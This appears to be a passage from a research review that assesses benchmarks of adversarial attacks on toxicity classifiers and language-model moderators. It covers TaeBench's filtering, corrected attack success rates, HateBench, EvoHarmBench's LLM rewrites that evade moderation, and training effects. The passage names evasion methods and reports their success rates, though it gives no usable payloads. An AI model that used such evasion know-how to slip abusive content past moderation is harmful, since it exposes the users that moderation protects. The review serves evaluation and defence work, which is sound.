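For toxic comments, the most direct estimate comes from TaeBench, a collection of altered comments that Zhu and colleagues built using 25 attack recipes. A recipe combines a way of changing words with a set of constraints and a search method. Twenty were variants of ToxicTrap, and the other five were general attacks on text classifiers, including TextBugger and TextFooler, which they adapted to get toxic comments classified as harmless. They ran the recipes against three classifiers of their own, two trained on Wikipedia comments and one on tweets, and collected 936,742 altered comments that had fooled them. ToxicTrap's variants produced two-thirds of these, so the results mostly reflect that attack.

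### From 936,742 texts to 264,672

The researchers put the texts through four automatic filters and had people judge a sample of about 200 texts at each stage. Three people judged each text for toxicity, and a fourth settled any disagreement.

| Stage | Texts left | Texts dropped at this stage | Still-toxic share in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | – | 88.53% |
| After dropping exact duplicates | 475,248 | 461,494 | 88.78% |
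| After dropping poor grammar | 425,048 | 50,200 | 88.71% |
| After dropping unnatural text | 401,782 | 23,266 | 87.97% |
| After dropping text judged non-toxic | 264,672 | 137,110 | 94.17% |

TaeBench keeps only 28% of the raw output, mostly because it removes exact duplicates, so the other 72% were not necessarily all invalid. Duplicates made up more than two-thirds of the dropped texts, presumably because similar recipes often produce the same wording. Only a fifth of the dropped texts failed the toxicity filter.

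The grammar and naturalness filters barely changed the share of examples that were still toxic. The naturalness filter dropped 32% of the altered tweets that reached it but only about 2% of the altered Wikipedia comments, so it may have dropped text for its Twitter style as much as for the changes the attacks made.

With samples of 200, the raw share of 88.53% could plausibly be between 83% and 92%, and the final share of 94.17% between 90% and 97%. The improvement of 5.6 percentage points could be anywhere from close to zero to 11.

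The annotation form may have raised all of these shares. Its instructions suggested that annotators who found a text hard to understand look ahead to a later question, which showed the original comment. This advice was about judging naturalness, but the toxicity question was on the same form, so some annotators may have seen the original insult before settling on an answer.

### What the last filter cost

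The last filter used two models to remove texts that were no longer toxic. Going by the table above, it reduced the set from 401,782 texts, about 87.97% of them toxic, to 264,672, about 94.17% of them toxic.

| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 353,400 | 48,300 |
| After the filter | 249,200 | 15,400 |
| Removed | 104,200 (29%) | 32,900 (68%) |

The filter removed about two-thirds of the invalid texts (plausible range 38% to 84%), but also nearly a third of the valid ones (25% to 34%). The second estimate is fairly reliable. The first is less certain because it depends on the handful of non-toxic texts in each sample.

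Not all of the 104,200 discarded toxic texts were mistakes by the models, because the annotators used a broader definition of toxicity than Mistral, one of the two models. The headline figure, that 88.5% of the raw texts were toxic, might also have been lower under Jigsaw's narrower definition.

### Correcting an attack's success rate

An attack's corrected success rate is its original success rate multiplied by its still-toxic share. For example, an 80% success rate with an 88.5% share becomes about 71%. Given the sampling error in the share alone, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 67% to 74%.

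The success rate and the share still toxic have to come from the same attack, with one altered version per seed comment. TaeBench's 88.5% averages 25 recipes and counts a seed comment once for every version, so it is only a stand-in for the attack's own share, which nobody has measured. Multiplying an 80% success rate by the higher share after filtering, 94.17%, gives 75%, but the filter would also have thrown out the only successful version of some seed comments. Anyone who uses the filtered share therefore has to recalculate the success rate after filtering.

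Zhu and colleagues don't report how often annotators call the unaltered seed comments toxic, so some of the missing 11.5% may have nothing to do with the attacks. Suppose annotators would not call 5 in every 100 seed comments toxic. A classifier that calls those five harmless is correct, so they should be excluded from both the successes and the comments attacked. Of the remaining 95 seed comments, about 71 have a version that is toxic and fools the classifier, which gives a corrected rate of 71 ÷ 95, or 75%. If annotators would call only 90 in every 100 toxic, the rate would be 79%. Both figures assume that no alteration made a harmless comment toxic, and that the attack succeeded equally often on toxic and harmless seed comments.

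### Attackers who check their own work

The corrected rate would be higher for an attacker who read each successful version and resumed the search if the insult was gone. In the 80% example, about nine of every 100 attacks succeed with a version that is no longer toxic. If a second search were as likely to produce a toxic version as the first, it would do so for eight of those nine, raising the corrected rate from 71% to 79%. The actual gain would be smaller, because some comments are probably hard to alter without ruining the insult. The rate can't exceed 80%, since the search found no successful version for the other 20 comments.

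*HateBench* (2025) attacked three classifiers with 120 hateful texts written by language models. Three of the paper's authors then judged 450 altered texts, 30 for each combination of attack and classifier. They counted a text as equally hateful only if it was still hateful and still targeted the same group.

TextFooler often failed this test because it changed the words that named the group. The researchers reran it with a constraint that kept those words unchanged. Each corrected rate in this table is the product of the two published figures.

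| Classifier | Success | Equally hateful | Corrected | Success with constraint | Equally hateful with constraint | Corrected with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 96.6% | 73.3% | 71% | 85.2% | 95.4% | 81% |
| Moderation | 97.4% | 92.6% | 90% | 95.5% | 96.2% | 92% |
| TweetHate | 97.5% | 85.7% | 84% | 95.2% | 100.0% | 95% |

The constraint lowered the attack success rate and raised the corrected rate on every classifier. Each share is based on at most 30 texts, so any one of these gains could be luck, though all three went the same way. A constraint aimed at the particular way an attack goes wrong can therefore make the attack more effective by the corrected rate, which is the measure that matters. By contrast, the strict general thresholds that Morris and colleagues imposed on reviews cut success to a small fraction.

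Correction can also change which attack looks strongest. Against Perspective, PWWS succeeded 93.3% of the time and TextBugger 84.9%, but more of TextBugger's texts were still equally hateful, so the corrected rates are 67% for PWWS and 72% for TextBugger. The rate for an attack that paraphrased whole sentences fell from 82.4% to 29%. Because the share of texts that stay hateful varies so much between attacks, TaeBench's average is a poor guide to any single attack.

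The more recent *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had a language model rewrite harmful posts from Chinese platforms over twelve rounds, and counted a rewrite only if it passed moderation and a judge model still recognised the harm. Seven leading language models acting as moderators missed an average of 80.3% of the rewrites. For abusive posts, they missed an average of 62.5%, ranging from 46.8% for GPT-5.5 to 78.6% for GLM 5.1.

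People who checked a sample of rewrites that had passed moderation agreed with 83.8% of the judge's "harmful" verdicts. If that held for all the rewrites, people would confirm about 67% of them as successes instead of the reported 80.3%. Jian and colleagues nevertheless call their rate a conservative lower bound, because in most disagreements the judge had underestimated the harm. The rate is a lower bound if the judge wrongly rejected harmful texts more often than it wrongly accepted harmless ones. The search also used the judge's scores to decide which rewriting strategies to keep, so over twelve rounds it may have favoured texts that the judge overrates, much as an ordinary attack favours texts that the classifier underrates.

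### The error floor of a benchmark

Invalid texts in a benchmark can also inflate the attack success rates it reports. TaeBench labels every item "toxic" and counts an attack as successful when a classifier labels the item "harmless". If 5.8% of the items are not toxic, a perfect classifier would still have a reported attack success rate of 5.8%, because it would correctly label those items harmless.

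The best system that Zhu and colleagues tested, Nemo Guardrails running on GPT-3.5-turbo, scored 8.94% on the test set made from Wikipedia comments and 7.31% on the one made from tweets. It is tempting to subtract 5.8% from these, but that is right only for a system that handles the invalid items correctly. In general:

reported rate = (toxic share × miss rate on toxic texts) + (non-toxic share × share of non-toxic texts called harmless)

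Nemo Guardrails' true miss rate on the Wikipedia set was 3.3% if it classified every non-toxic item as harmless, and 9.5% if it flagged them all. The true rate may be closer to the higher figure, because Nemo Guardrails flagged 60% of a separate set of 1,575 altered harmless comments, which the researchers had chosen for fooling another classifier. If it flagged non-toxic items in the Wikipedia set at the same rate, its true miss rate would be about 7%.

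So a system can improve its score on the benchmark by flagging too much. A program that labeled every text toxic would score 0%, better than a perfect classifier. A perfect classifier's score is also uncertain, because the sample used to estimate it is consistent with 3% to 10% of the items being non-toxic. At 10%, a perfect classifier would score worse than Nemo Guardrails did.

The floor hardly matters for weak classifiers. Llama Guard's 77.22% corresponds to a true miss rate between 76% and 82%. The comparison with unaltered comments matters more, because Llama Guard missed 43.83% of the toxic Wikipedia comments even without alteration. OpenAI's moderation service missed 24.10% of the unaltered comments and 21.68% of the altered ones, so its "attack success rate" doesn't measure the effect of an attack.

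But the two sets of comments differ. The altered texts all came from seed comments that the researchers' own classifiers had flagged, and these were probably more blatant than the average toxic comment. Isolating the effect of the alterations would require testing each system on the seed comments used to create the benchmark.

### Training on comments that are no longer toxic

Invalid texts in training data may also do harm by teaching a classifier to flag compliments. Zhu and colleagues trained two classifiers, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and detoxify (an open toxicity classifier), on altered comments with and without the filters. The filtered and unfiltered training sets were the same size.

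| Altered texts in the training data | DistilBERT: toxic texts missed | DistilBERT: harmless texts flagged | detoxify: toxic texts missed | detoxify: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.99% | 56.38% | 54.28% | 1.59% |
| Unfiltered toxic | 16.55% | 76.31% | 22.92% | 23.81% |
| Filtered toxic (TaeBench) | 14.58% | 75.05% | 23.25% | 23.02% |
| Filtered toxic and harmless, balanced | 16.29% | 53.02% | 22.92% | 3.97% |

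All the test texts were altered too. Training on altered comments helped both classifiers a great deal, but filtering those comments made little difference. Filtering lowered DistilBERT's miss rate by two percentage points and raised detoxify's by a third of a point.

Even DistilBERT's gain may not come from removing invalid texts. About half of the raw outputs were duplicates, so the unfiltered training set probably contained fewer distinct examples. The same filters had also selected the test texts, so the filtered training set resembled them more closely. And filtering only reduced the share of wrong labels from about 11.5% to 5.8%. An experiment that added known proportions of invalid texts to the same training set would be more informative, especially if people had checked every test item.

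The effect on harmless texts was larger. After training on altered toxic comments, DistilBERT flagged about 75% of altered harmless comments, up from 56%, and detoxify flagged about 23%, up from under 2%. Filtering the training texts made almost no difference. (Detoxify's published percentages match counts out of 126 texts. If that was the sample size, the results for the filtered and unfiltered versions differ by a single text.) Both models were trained on many altered comments labelled "toxic" and none labelled "harmless", so they may have learned to treat the alteration itself as a sign of abuse. Adding altered harmless comments to the training data removed most of the increase.

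Those comments were harmless from the start, so the test doesn't show what happens when an alteration removes an insult. The closest evidence is still Hosseini and colleagues' experiment with negated phrases, in which Perspective still gave high scores to phrases like "you're not an idiot". *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) looks for ways to protect Perspective from negation. It also reviews an earlier proposal to add sentiment analysis to toxicity models, which made little difference to the results. Neither negation study trains a classifier on invalid attack output, so the worry about flagging compliments remains plausible but untested.

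Training texts can also be valid but unrealistic. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on nine kinds of altered Wikipedia comments and tested it on *NoisyHate*, whose misspellings came from real users. The classifier did better on *NoisyHate* when they cut the training data to 20–60% of its full size. They attribute this to their alterations being more extreme than the ones people write.

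### Do recent papers ask readers?

Papers from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in what they check. *HateBench* comes closest to testing validity, but its own authors judged the texts and compared each one with the original. *Harder to Defend* (2026), which generates toxic Chinese text, also asked about harm directly. Three annotators with a background in Chinese linguistics rated samples from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, indirectness, naturalness and likelihood of evading moderation. At the last stage, which disguised the wording, the rating for evading moderation rose from 3.77 to 4.05, while naturalness fell from 4.20 to 3.59. People who have to guess whether a text will evade a filter know what the study is about, and may look harder for hidden abuse than an ordinary reader would.

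Other papers check only whether the altered text is legible, so its toxicity has to be inferred. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) had four annotators rate how understandable altered sentences were and discarded any that scored below 3 out of 5. The resulting benchmark has 20,087 texts. Since 3 is only the midpoint of the scale, some of these may be hard to read. *SinoGlyphBench* had two annotators try to recover the original character from each of 572 altered forms. They usually could, which is good evidence that people can recognize individual altered characters, but weaker evidence about whole comments.

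Yang and colleagues' participants knew that the study was about harmful language, so the researchers ran two extra surveys in which every text was harmless, a control that most of this work lacks. People reported harmful content in only 2.7% and 3.4% of judgements, so expectation alone can't explain the high recognition rates in the main study.

At the other extreme, *All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) reports that its best attack evaded detection for 86.8% of hateful tweets. Kahu and Ahuja measured edit distance and showed examples to their classmates during a presentation, where everyone agreed that the hateful meaning had survived, but they write that they did no extensive user study. The 86.8% is also generous because it includes about 7 percentage points of tweets for which Perspective returned no score, and it counts tweets that moved only from "toxic" to "maybe toxic".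 The paper appeared in 2025, but its references stop in 2019, so it may reflect the research practices of that time.

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) describe a word-replacement attack that reduces classifiers to near-zero accuracy with changes they call semantically imperceptible. They don't mention testing these changes on readers when they describe the attack. One published example is convincing, because "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" is just as insulting when "observations" becomes "terms".

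However, the near-zero accuracy appears to cover only texts selected because they fooled the classifier. The attack succeeded on between 33% and 69% of comments, depending on the classifier and dataset. Most of the successes against the Wikipedia classifiers did not involve toxic comments. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments attacked were toxic, yet the attack on the BERT classifier succeeded 5,026 times, so at least 88% of those successes were harmless comments that the classifier then labeled toxic. Readers would have to judge whether these altered comments were still harmless, because a replacement word can introduce an insult.
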